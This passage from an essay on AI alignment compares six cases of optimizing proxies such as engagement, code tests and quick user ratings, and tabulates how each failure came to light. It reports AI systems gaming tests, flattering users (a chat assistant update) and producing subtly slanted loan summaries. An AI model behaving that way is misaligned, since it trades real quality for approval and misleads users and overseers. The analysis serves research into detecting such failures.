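A developer could use one group of judges in training and keep another for checks. The second group could catch tricks that work only on the first, but it would be little help against arguments that fool careful people in general. The groups should therefore differ in knowledge as well as membership.

### The six cases side by side

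The table shows which parts of the standard each case offers evidence for. It includes Arthur's case because the other cases are meant to test it.

| Case | Proxies compared | Reference standard | Which tracked the goal better | Optimization pressure | How failure came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-directed agent | Considered approval and a fixed goal | None, a thought experiment | Unknown | None | Christiano expects people to see poor work |
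| Social media feeds | Engagement and stated wishes | Users' reports and measures of hostility | Stated wishes for enjoyment, unclear for understanding opponents | Heavy on engagement, almost none on stated wishes | Complaints and internal research |
| Program code | Tests and reviewers | Hidden tests and maintainers' decisions | Thorough tests for correctness, maintainers for other qualities | Heavy on tests, lighter on stand-ins for reviewers | Reading the code, and hidden tests |
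| Chat assistants | Users' quick ratings and testers' impressions | Written principles and signs of regret | Testers, though only vaguely | Heavy on ratings, none on testers' views | Public reaction within days, while averages hid targeted harm |
| Shopping advice | Opinions before and after the outcome | A fixed requirement | Opinions after the outcome | Equal, on small models | Telling buyers what they had bought |
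| MONA | Later rewards and foresight approval | Designers' knowledge of the exploit | Foresight approval | Equal, on short tasks built for the purpose | Reserved tests and swapped nationalities |

In all five cases with data, evidence that training hadn't used exposed the failure, such as a hidden test in one case and a delivered television in another. The cases also show that quick or uninformed human judgement is a poor target under optimization pressure. In the coding study, the simulated chats and the shop, training on it raised approval without a matching gain in quality.

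The cases differ on whether the judge should see results, since seeing them helped in the shop but did harm in the loan experiment. They also differ on metrics. A thorough metric beat human judgement on programs, but no feed has a comparable one.

Faults were easier to notice when they affected everyone in much the same way than when they showed only if someone compared cases. This mattered more than whether the proxy was a metric or approval. Metric failures were often obvious and approval failures often hard to see, but there were exceptions to both. The public noticed the flattering update to GPT-4o, a failure of approval, within days. The slanted loan summaries came from an outcome metric, yet no one reading a single summary would have spotted the problem.

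Only the shop and the MONA experiments put equal pressure on the proxies they compared. Both varied the timing of the judgement or what it could take into account, and both used models or formulas as judges during training. So no experiment has yet compared considered human judgement with an outcome metric under the conditions the four tests require.

Code would be a good place to start. A developer could train one copy of a model on automated tests and another on the verdicts of maintainers who had time and good tools, until the two were equally useful. Verdicts from other maintainers and a year of bug reports would then serve as the reference standard. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. At two hours each, that many comparisons would take one person 4,000 hours, or roughly two working years.
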